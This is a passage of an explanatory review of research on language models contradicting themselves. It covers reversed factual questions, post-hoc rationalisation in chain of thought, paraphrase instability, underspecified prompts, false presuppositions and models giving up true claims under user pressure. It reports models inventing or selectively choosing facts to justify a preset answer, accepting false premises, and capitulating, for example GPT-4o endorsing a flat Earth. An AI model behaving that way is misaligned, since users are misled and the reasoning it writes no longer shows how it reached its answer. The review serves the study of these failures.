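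The revised version of the study, from 2026, has 4,834 pairs covering 29 kinds of fact, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the latitudes of lakes. The researchers chose obscure subjects, required at least two sources for each value, and kept the values apart (by at least two years for release dates, for example). They tested 15 models, plus one base model for comparison. Each model wrote a chain of thought and then a yes or a no, ten times per question, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. They flagged a pair only if it met three criteria:

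1. The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
2. Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points from an even split.
3. The question with more wrong answers was one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The first criterion requires at least 15 of the 20 answers to a pair to be the same word. If every answer is yes or no, an answer to one question in such a pair will contradict an answer to the other at least half the time. But the criteria miss many contradictions. A model that answered yes or no at random, with equal probability, would contradict itself half the time, yet almost none of its pairs would meet the criteria. The rates therefore measure only systematic contradiction, which is part of the total.

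GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent, or about 650 of the 4,834 pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rate of 7.42 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering.

Random sampling does not explain these results. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 13.1 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 and 12.7 per cent at 1.0, and similar types of question were affected at both settings. For eight models with low rates, the researchers drew 100 new answers to each question in the flagged pairs, and an average of 76.5 per cent of the pairs still met the criteria. Some drop was likely, since a few pairs will have qualified by chance the first time.

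Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradiction rate rose from 0.04 to 0.25 per cent when its reasoning budget grew to 64,000 tokens. With the smaller budget, at least one of its ten answers was "unknown" on 27.1 per cent of questions, compared with 6.5 per cent with the larger one. The very low rate was thus partly due to the model declining to answer. A model can avoid contradicting itself about the date of an obscure film by answering "unknown", which is usually what a user would want if the model can't give the date reliably.

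### Changed facts and switched arguments

Two contradictory answers can rest on contradictory facts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and yes again when asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages for both questions, but it put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages in seven of ten answers to the first question and at about 600 in all ten answers to the second.

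In other pairs of questions, the facts stay the same but the model changes the standard it applies to them. The Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24 degrees south, and the Ajay is a river in India, at about 23 degrees north. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Is Salar de Arizaro located south of Ajay River?" It answered no in 126 of 200 samples. In many of these, it gave the locations correctly but argued that places on different continents are too far apart for one to be "directly south" of the other. When asked whether the Ajay is south of the Salar de Arizaro, the model answered no in 198 of 200 samples. For this question, it compared the latitudes and raised no objection about continents.

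If "south of" only compares latitudes, one correct answer is yes and the other is no. If it also requires the places to be near each other, both correct answers are no, and the two replies do not contradict each other. The conflict is in the background premise about what "south of" requires.

The researchers used a language model to sort the flagged pairs by pattern, then took medians across the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs each.

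| Pattern in the flagged pairs | Median share |
|---|---|
| Changed facts, with no switch of argument | 52% |
| Switched argument, with or without changed facts | 45% |
| Switched argument, with the facts unchanged | 18% |

The figures need not add up to 100, because the rows overlap and each median is taken over models. The patterns are also not clearly separated. When asked which of two Californian postcodes lies further west, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes argued that American postcodes rise from west to east, and for the reversed question it sometimes argued that they rise from east to west. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a switched argument, but the two rules also contradict each other as claims of fact.

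Some flagged pairs contain no change of premise. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, correctly reasoned that one Syrian site was north of another and that the second was therefore south of the first, but then answered no when asked whether it was south. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning made this kind of error in 93.7 per cent of its flagged pairs and changed facts in only 14.3 per cent. Since 1.84 per cent of all its pairs were flagged, it changed facts in roughly one pair in 400. Estimates of how often premises contradict each other have to exclude pairs that contain only this kind of error.

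### Different recall or a ready-made answer

Arcuschin and colleagues consider two explanations for why a model would give a book 200 more pages when the question is reversed. The first is recall, in which the wording affects which facts the model retrieves, and those facts determine the answer. The second is rationalisation, in which the model already leans towards yes or no and produces facts that fit. The researchers favour rationalisation but say they have not established the direction of causation. If recall is the cause, the written reasoning may still show how the model reached its answer, even though the facts are unstable. If rationalisation is the cause, the reasoning does not show what decided the answer.

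The case of Zhao E, a woman of ancient China, favours recall. Asked whether she died before Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133, GPT-4o described her as a warrior or heroine of the Eastern Han dynasty (AD 25 to 220) in all ten answers. When the names were reversed, it described her as a twelfth-century poet in six answers and an empress in one. Only three of these ten answers were wrong, so in several the model gave Zhao E a new identity and still reached the correct conclusion. A tendency to invent facts to support a yes would not explain those changes.

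A case about two Indian films is harder to explain by recall alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, answered yes in 25 of 25 samples when asked whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and yes in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but placed the other film before or after 1999 as its answer required. Asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model said it did not know, but with extended reasoning it gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2013. If it had drawn dates from that range regardless of the question, some of its 25 answers to the first question should have been no. The question's wording clearly influenced the date, but a defender of the recall explanation could reply that asking about a film "released later" just leads the model to recall different dates.

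Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that models often keep one fact the same and vary the other. The film case suggests a simpler explanation than deliberate selection: the model had learned the date of *Taal* but not that of *Puratchikkaaran*, so only the second date could easily vary. The second and third criteria select for contradictions that follow the model's general lean, so finding that pattern in the flagged pairs is not informative. However, separate statistical tests in the first version of the study confirmed the lean, finding that every model leaned towards yes or no on some types of question.

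The researchers looked for signs of this lean before the model began to write. They used *probes*, small statistical models trained to extract information from a network's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). A probe used the activations from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as it processed the prompt to predict how often the model would say yes to that type of question. To make sure the probe was not just memorising topics, the researchers trained it on 28 of the 29 kinds of fact and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each kind. The best probe accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the yes rate. This is good evidence that the lean exists before the model writes any reasoning. It does not show that the lean caused the facts to change, because the researchers only predicted behaviour and did not alter the activations.

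In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found, for each of five small models, a direction in the activations that predicted the final answer. They then pushed the activations along it while the model wrote. Many answers flipped, and the models often stated a false premise that supported the new answer. One model that had reasoned correctly about Lionel Messi described him as a basketball player when pushed this way. Pushing a model towards an answer can therefore make it state false facts. It is unknown whether a model's milder lean towards an answer in an ordinary question has the same effect. The method also had little success in changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tested.

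In some pairs (a median of 18 per cent), the argument switched but the facts did not, so differences in factual recall cannot be the complete explanation. This does not prove rationalisation, because a question's wording might prompt a different standard of argument just as it might prompt a different date. The salt-flat question could have done so by naming the South American place first.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both causes. The study asked ten open models which of two things had the larger value (the longer river, the taller building) and also asked for each value on its own. The models' choices often didn't match the values they gave, and they would have been more accurate if they had followed those values. The order of the names had more influence than any other shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to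 be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Reversing "Is X bigger than Y?" also swaps the order of the names, so a model that favours whichever comes first would say yes both times, without recalling any fact.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before choosing, their choices agreed with their separately stated figures more often, by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, but some disagreement remained. In the sample of reasoning that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In other cases, the numbers differed from those it gave when asked directly, and were sometimes closer to the truth. Rationalisation and unstable recall probably both occur, and both are more likely when the model knows a fact only weakly.

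### What better filtering did to the rates

The first version of the reversed-question experiment gave much higher figures. It used 7,400 question pairs, many of them ambiguous. One question was whether the city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, a city in Ukraine. The Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 26.98 square kilometres and the English one gives 59.39, so a model that cites different areas in different answers may be relying on different sources.

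For the revised version, the researchers had a language model check whether each question could be read in more than one way, then check that answering yes to both questions in a pair, or no to both, would be a contradiction. They read several dozen questions of each kind themselves, tightened the filter, and repeated this for five rounds.

| Model | Pairs flagged, first version | Pairs flagged, revised version |
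|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 16.3% | 1.84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 2.09% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.3% | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.9% | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 3.2% | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues summarise the change as a fall from 3.2–19.6 per cent to 0.04–13.5 per cent. These ranges understate the fall, because the 13.5 per cent is for GPT-4o-mini, which was not in the first version. The rate fell by more than 80 per cent for every model in the table except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The fall may not be entirely due to ambiguity. The first version paired neighbouring items from a sorted list, which produced many close comparisons, while the revised version required a minimum gap between the values.

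To check the filter, one of the researchers judged 800 questions without seeing the filter's results. In a new set of 400, the filter removed 45 of the 56 questions that the researcher found ambiguous, along with 73 clear ones. About 2 per cent of the pairs left after filtering, or nearly 100, were still ambiguous. DeepSeek R1 had only about 18 flagged pairs, so leftover ambiguity could in principle account for every flagged pair from the models with the lowest rates, but it cannot account for all 650 from GPT-4o-mini.

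A further test on 2,650 new pairs of places supports the same conclusion. The researchers chose places with nearly the same longitude for questions about north and south, and nearly the same latitude for east and west, which removes most of the doubt about what "south of" means. GPT-4o-mini still had a rate of 9.06 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku 4.72 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of zero.

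Other consistency benchmarks deserve the same suspicion. Unless a benchmark's ambiguous questions have been counted, they could account for most of the measured inconsistency. Letting models decline to answer does not replace this check. When Arcuschin and colleagues allowed "N/A" as an answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42 to 4.76 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly.

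### Paraphrased questions

Most users do not reverse their questions, but they do phrase them in different ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models, all released before 2026, on paraphrases of questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The models answered with deterministic decoding, equivalent to temperature 0.

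Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23 per cent of questions, the answer to the original wording received a different grade from the most common one across all the wordings. In up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets, the answers received at least two different grades. The results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, are an example of a steady average hiding these changes.

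| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, majority of wordings | Original differs from majority | Any disagreement in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by a tenth of a percentage point because the numbers of correct answers it gained and lost were nearly equal. The small Llama model declined to answer 95.3 per cent of the time on a subset of the same questions, which may partly explain why it looks like the steadiest of the four.

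These figures don't measure how often models contradict themselves on facts. Answers to factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a model that names a date under one wording and declines under another counts as disagreeing with itself, although it has made only one claim. Two different wrong dates count as agreement, because both are graded "incorrect". The grading may therefore miss many contradictions, since both sentences were false in most of those that Mündler and colleagues found in ChatGPT's output. The checks on the paraphrases confirm that two wordings mean the same thing, but they don't rule out ambiguity, because a faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous as the original.

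Deterministic decoding removes most of the randomness, but it exaggerates small effects. Suppose a model gives one date a probability of 52 per cent and another 48 per cent, and a paraphrase reverses those figures. For a one-word answer, deterministic decoding turns this slight shift into a complete change of answer. With random sampling, answers to the two wordings would conflict with each other only 0.16 percentage points more often than repeated answers to the same wording. A flip under deterministic decoding shows that wording can change which answer is most likely, but not how far the probabilities moved.

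Qwen3 models gave inconsistent answers less often when they were larger or wrote a long chain of thought, but neither change eliminated the problem. Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one rewording correctly after getting the original wrong. They take this as a sign of knowledge that the model cannot reliably retrieve. Some of these correct answers must be luck, since a model that guesses will also do better with several attempts.

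### More recent models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports how often five samples from the same model all agreed on 1,037 practice questions for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Among three models from 2025, all five samples agreed on 92.8 per cent of questions for GPT-5, 91.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 93.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LSAT tests reasoning, and each question supplies most of the information needed to answer it, so this high agreement is weak evidence of how consistently the models would recall a fact such as the length of an obscure book.

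*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of models released in 2026. In the math problem it uses, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The researchers added a bracketed note that the dataset lists Alex's weight as 497, which would make the total 622. Out of ten samples per model, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three.

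All three models detected the mismatch. GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually treated the recorded weight as a correction, while Claude usually kept to the stated relation. Each model's ten samples form 45 pairs, of which 9 conflict for GPT-5.5, 21 for Claude and none for Gemini. Claude's samples contradicted each other most often, even though Claude accepted the recorded weight least often. One arithmetic problem cannot establish a general rate for any of these models, and Gemini's ten identical answers are consistent with it giving a different answer up to 26 per cent of the time.

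## Premises that come from the request

A request can shape an answer's premises by leaving a gap that the model has to fill or by taking something for granted, which the model may accept. A user who asks for help booking a train to Paris leaves the date open, while one who asks why the nine o'clock train is always late assumes that it is. Gaps can lead to contradictory premises when the same prompt is rerun, but assumptions in the request do so mainly when two users ask about the same thing with opposite assumptions.

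### When every sample fills the gap the same way

Tools such as ClarifyGPT try to detect underspecified requests by sampling. This relies on the assumption that if several different programs would satisfy a request, a model that answers it ten times should write several different programs. The tools draw a set of programs, run them all on the same inputs, and group those that give the same outputs. If there is more than one group, the tool treats the request as unclear and asks the user a question.

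Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption in the experiment described earlier, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used altered descriptions of the short programming tasks in the MBPP benchmark. One set was ambiguous, one left out a requirement, and one contained contradictory requirements. They counted two programs as the same interpretation if both gave the same output on every test input in the benchmark.

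On average, the assumption held. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs gave different outputs 2.79 times as often on underspecified tasks as on the originals. But all ten samples behaved alike on 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration.

Richter and Papadakis call it *semantic collapse* when every sample settles on the same interpretation of a request that allows several. The collapse is benign if the user wanted that interpretation and detrimental if not. The mixed-list task described earlier, which comes from the original benchmark, is a detrimental case. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, although the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Because the programs were consistently based on the same wrong premise about what the user wanted, a user who reran the prompt as a check would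 have become more confident in the wrong program.

Detrimental collapse affected at least 10 per cent of the original MBPP tasks and between 23 and 55 per cent of the underspecified ones. "Wrong" here means different from what the original author intended, and the alterations had hidden or removed some evidence of that intention. A human programmer who saw only the altered text might guess no better, but could ask for clarification. A tool that asks only when its samples disagree would not ask in these cases.

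Drawing more samples reveals some hidden disagreement, as the earlier figures for 25 samples showed, but only modestly raises the chance of finding the right program. On the ambiguous tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time with one sample. With 25 samples, it produced at least one correct program on 52.1 per cent of these tasks, compared with 85.2 per cent when given the original descriptions. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 also had a modest effect, reducing detrimental collapse from 15.1 to 10.3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini on the original tasks.

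Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed. A second language model, which was given the intended program, played the user. Success on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, still well below the 75.8 per cent for the original descriptions. On 23.0 per cent of the tasks, the samples all agreed on a wrong program from the start, so the model asked nothing. On others it asked about the wrong thing, as it would if two wrong programs differed only in how they handled an empty list and it asked about empty lists. All the failures, 48.7 per cent of tasks, ended with the samples agreeing on a wrong program.

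Contradictory samples are therefore a useful sign that a prompt left something open, but agreement among samples is weak evidence that it left nothing open. For example, if every login program that *AssumptionMiner* examined had stored passwords with MD5, that choice would still be a background premise and a bad one.

### Defaults that change with the prompt and the model

A premise that stays the same across reruns may still change when a developer edits another part of the prompt or a company updates the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*What Prompts Don't Say*, 2025) studied three tasks businesses might give a model: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each task, wrote prompts that each stated ten of them, and measured how often the outputs met all 20. For example, a travel prompt might ask for a friendly tone but not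 mention visas. If the model then plans a week in China without mentioning them either, it writes as if the traveller can simply enter the country.

When a prompt left out a requirement, the models' outputs still met it at least 98 per cent of the time in 41.1 per cent of cases. This share was highest for requirements about format (70.7 per cent) and lowest for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather (22.9 per cent).

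These guesses depended on the rest of the prompt. How often outputs met an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice that for stated requirements. Some of this variation could be legitimate, because the prompts stated different combinations of requirements, and a prompt that demands brevity gives a good reason to omit a warning. However, when Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts between requirements, the contrast grew, with standard deviations of 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. The remaining variation looks more like premise drift, since whether a traveller needs a visa, for example, does not depend on the prompt's other instructions.

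Updates to the models also changed their defaults. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 70B. After an update, performance drops of more than 20 per cent were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements (5.9 per cent of them) as for stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made its outputs 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim.

Some of these changes don't involve contradictory premises. A text that is hard to skim doesn't contradict one that is easy to skim, and a plan that omits visas is compatible with one that mentions them. The study shows that unstated choices are unstable, but it doesn't measure how many of them are conflicting premises.

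Stating every requirement in a prompt has a drawback, because models follow long lists less reliably. When a prompt stated a single requirement, outputs met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving out requirements that a model meets without being told can therefore improve its work, but the developer then has to check after every update that the model still meets them.

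### Opposite questions about the same thing

Suppose one user asks a model, "Why did the Egyptians build the Great Sphinx east of the Nile?" and another asks why they built it west of the Nile. It stands to the west. The two answers could come to rest on contradictory premises as follows:

1. Each question presupposes a location, because asking why something is so takes for granted that it is so.
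2. The model answers each question as asked. An answer that starts with "because" accepts the location without comment.
3. The model needs a reason, so it supplies one. It might tell the first user that the Egyptians buried their kings on the side where the sun rises, and the second that they buried them on the side where it sets.
4. The two claims about burials contradict each other, although neither user mentioned burials.

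Under the working definition, the burial custom is a background premise because the model added it and relied on it without argument, while the location is not, since each user supplied it. The custom is false, and it gives the user who was already wrong about the Sphinx a reason to keep the mistaken belief.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answer changes when a question is worded positively or negatively but the evidence stays the same. They took treatments and conditions from 368 reviews of medical research and wrote pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Other pairs mentioned a friend, a doctor or an online testimonial that had praised or criticised the treatment. Eight models answered the questions, and both prompts in a pair included summaries of the same clinical trials. Another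 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the effect on the medical outcome described in each answer as an increase, a decrease, no change or uncertain.

Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2 per cent of the time, while answers to a positive question and its negative counterpart agreed 72.0 per cent. Disagreement rose from 23.8 to 28.0 per cent, so most of it would have occurred without any change of wording. Some disagreements were not contradictions, since "higher" and "uncertain" can both be reasonable readings of weak evidence.

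The 4.2-percentage-point difference is not an exact measure of the effect of wording, because Yun and colleagues did not rerun the negative questions. If two answers to the same negative question disagreed 30 per cent of the time, disagreement between answers to the same wording would average 26.9 per cent across the two wordings, and the change in wording would account for only about 1 point. If answers to the negative question disagreed less often than answers to the positive question, the effect would be larger than 4.2 points.

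The gap was wider in multi-turn conversations (7.7 points) than for single questions (3.0 points). In these conversations, the user first asked how effective (or ineffective) the treatment was, then cited a friend and online testimonials, and then drew a conclusion about whether it was safe. In the last message, the user thanked the model for its advice and said they would proceed with the treatment "as you recommended", or avoid it because the model had discouraged it. This message could contain a false presupposition, since the model might have recommended nothing. For most models, the gap widened as the conversation went on.

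In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) added a neutral wording for comparison. They gave nine open models multiple-choice questions that were neutral, named the right option or named a wrong one. In one case, somebody wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, which experts classed as a question about courts. Accuracy was 55 to 62 per cent on neutral questions, 70 to 90 per cent when the question named the right option, and 48 to 62 per cent when it named a wrong one. Seven of the nine models did worse when the question named a wrong option than when it was neutral.

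These results combine plain questions ("Is this a consumer question?") with ones that suggest what the user believes ("This is a consumer question, right?"), so they don't show whether naming an option is enough to influence a model. Kim and colleagues also report that models answered every multiple-choice version correctly in only 1.4 to 35.2 per cent of cases. This test is harsh because each case had about 33 versions. A model that answered each version correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right in only 37 per cent of cases. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and answered without a chain of thought.

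### How strongly the user states a false premise

Reasoning before answering might give a model a chance to notice a false premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi tested this in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, each presupposing the claim more strongly than the last. For the claim that the Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the weakest request was to verify it, and the strongest was a demand for a comprehensive report confirming it. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or did neither.

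Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to reject 26 to 42 per cent of false claims. The table shows four of the models with reasoning turned on. An answer that neither agreed nor disagreed counts as a failure to reject.

| Wording of the request | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you verify whether…" | 21% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
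| "It has come to my attention that…" | 31% | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| "It is widely accepted that…" | 37% | 32% | 33% | 24% |
| Asks for help writing an article that confirms it | 50% | 39% | 39% | 30% |
| Demands a report that confirms it | 70% | 47% | 37% | 41% |

In the first row, these models failed to reject 16 to 21 per cent of false claims when the user asked neutrally, presumably because they often did not know the claims were false. Calling the same claims widely accepted added another 8 to 15 percentage points, an increase that ignorance alone can't explain.

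The last two rows are harder to interpret because the user asks for a different kind of work. A person who wants an article in favour of a claim may be preparing for a debate, and a model that writes it may be following the instruction without treating the claim as true. The rise to 70 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B therefore probably overstates how easily a user can change what that model takes for granted.

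Stronger wording also increased agreement with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on them rose from 80.3 per cent with the neutral question to 91.4 per cent with the demand for a report. The models agreed more with whatever the user had stated, so their scores fell when the user was wrong.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3-32B supported a false claim. In 57 per cent, the model expressed uncertainty in its chain of thought. In most of these cases, it then made small factual errors while assembling evidence and built on them in later steps. In 43 per cent of the answers, the model selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. This resembles the third step in the Sphinx example, where a model adds premises of its own to support the user's. About 12 per cent of the answers contained invented evidence, nearly always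 when the user had asked for an article or report. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't measure how often reasoning led a model to catch a false premise.

### Giving up a premise under argument

A user can also try to argue a model out of a premise that it first stated correctly. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested claims on which many other beliefs depend, which they call core beliefs or *core commitments*. For example, giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would require a person to rethink all counting and measurement, whereas learning that a friend has left Germany would change few other beliefs. They argue that a model should keep a core commitment throughout a conversation that offers no evidence against it.

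They chose five claims: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. In each conversation, the user asserted the opposite, and the model corrected it. The user then used four kinds of pressure:

- sceptical arguments that the model only repeats its training data and cannot check it;
- appeals to friendship and trust;
- criticism of the way the model was arguing;
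- demands that the model apply its earlier concessions to the claim itself.

The researchers counted a response as a *capitulation* if the model endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement about the true one. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five runs for each claim, and report that every model capitulated. Appeals to trust were enough to make the older models capitulate. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but capitulated to sceptical arguments combined with criticism of how the models argued. Companies had trained some of these newer models to be less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users), but the results can't show whether that training caused the improvement.

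In one conversation, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and used that as a premise for further claims. It wrote that ships fade into haze instead of dipping below the horizon, and that the Sun circles overhead like a lamp. The premise contradicted what GPT-4o had said before the user began pressuring it. This looks like premise drift, because the user had provided no new evidence about the Earth, but GPT-4o may have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies that were explicitly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. Some of their prompts also told the model to state the false claim without caveats, and a model might do that just to follow the instruction.

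The finding that every model capitulated is weaker than it sounds. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in just one of five runs, and the study reports no rates. The researchers did not put the same pressure on minor claims, such as where a friend lives, so the study can't show whether models abandon core claims less readily than others. They also did not test people, some of whom might say that the Earth is flat to end such a conversation. They left out moral and political claims, which models may abandon more or less easily.

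The sceptical argument itself gives little reason to abandon any particular claim. According to the argument, a model would have asserted the opposite if its training data had contained the opposite, and it cannot check the data, so it should treat all claims as equally uncertain. Even if this were sound, it would apply equally to "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", so it could justify suspending judgement about everything, but not asserting that the Earth is flat. A model could also admit that it has no rebuttal and still be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that the argument's premises are true.

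Sokol and colleagues report that no model took this last course when it capitulated. That is true by definition, since a model that kept its claim would not have capitulated. A more informative measure would be how often models kept a claim after admitting they could not answer the argument.

### When to accept a user's premise

Accepting what another person takes for granted is usually just cooperative. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) compares "I have to take my dog to the vet" with "I have to take my penguin to the vet". A listener who didn't know about either animal would probably accept the dog but might question the penguin. A model that asked for proof of the dog would be tiresome, and the user is in a far better position to know whether they have one.

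A model has better grounds to challenge a premise about public facts, where it may know more than the user. How much depends on the premise also matters. If somebody asks for the opening hours of the Great Sphinx "east of the Nile", the mistake doesn't affect the answer, and a brief correction is enough. If the same person asks which side of the river to stay on, an answer that accepts the mistake could lead them to book a hotel on the wrong bank. If they ask for a short story set at a Sphinx on the east bank, the model doesn't need to correct anything.

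Sieker and colleagues tested models on presuppositions that people would be expected to reject. They wrote 1,104 questions in German that falsely placed a politician at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the conference of the conservative CDU. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84 per cent of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 16 per cent and Mistral 7B in 2 per cent. All three models are now old, and two were small for their time. The task is also harder than it looks, because politicians do sometimes address other parties and a model's training data can't cover every speech. "I know of no such speech" would often be a better answer than a flat denial, and much better than accepting the premise and describing the applause.

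How readily a model should defer to a user depends on the task and on what the user wants. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that however often a model defers overall, it should not, on average, defer more often when it is more confident in its answer. A model that stood by its guess at an obscure film's release date but routinely gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would be inconsistent by this standard, provided that it was more confident about the arithmetic.

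## Norms and value judgements

Advice about what someone should do depends on a norm as well as on facts, and the norm often goes unstated. Suppose a user writes, "My colleague has been signing off safety checks he never did. Should I report him?" The advice in one sample is to speak to him privately first, because going over his head would betray his trust. In another, it is to report him today, because somebody could get hurt. The first answer relies on a norm of loyalty and the second on a norm of preventing harm to third parties. Each answer depends on its norm mattering more, but neither includes an argument that it does.

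### Compatible norms, different facts and real conflicts

"Colleagues owe each other loyalty" and "people should prevent harm to strangers" are compatible, and most people accept both. If the two samples presuppose nothing stronger than these norms, their premises differ but do not contradict each other.

Two samples might also share a norm, such as "report a colleague if his conduct could seriously hurt someone", but assume different facts. One might assume that the colleague inspects office chairs and the other that he inspects lifts. The contradiction is then about the facts, and the user can settle it by saying what the colleague inspects.

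Two norms contradict each other only if they imply opposite judgements about the same case. For example, one sample might assume that loyalty to a colleague comes before the safety of people in unchecked lifts, while another assumes the reverse. No further fact about the lifts would resolve this contradiction.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on whistleblowing, with questions about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models favoured reporting more often when the crime was serious and less often when the culprit was close to the witness. A single norm that weighs harm against loyalty would produce this pattern, so these differences are not evidence of contradictory norms.

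The researchers also varied the question. On average, the models said yes more than 90 per cent of the time when asked whether it is right to report the crime, or whether they would report it themselves, but about half the time when asked whether people do report such crimes. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but that loyalty stops people from doing so. These two answers are compatible, because people often fail to do what is right, although the study describes the gap as an inconsistency. Merely counting words about fairness and loyalty in the models' explanations would wrongly suggest a change of norm.

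### Questionnaires about politics and values

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with no neutral option. They presented each proposition with ten wordings of the opening question, at temperature 0. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

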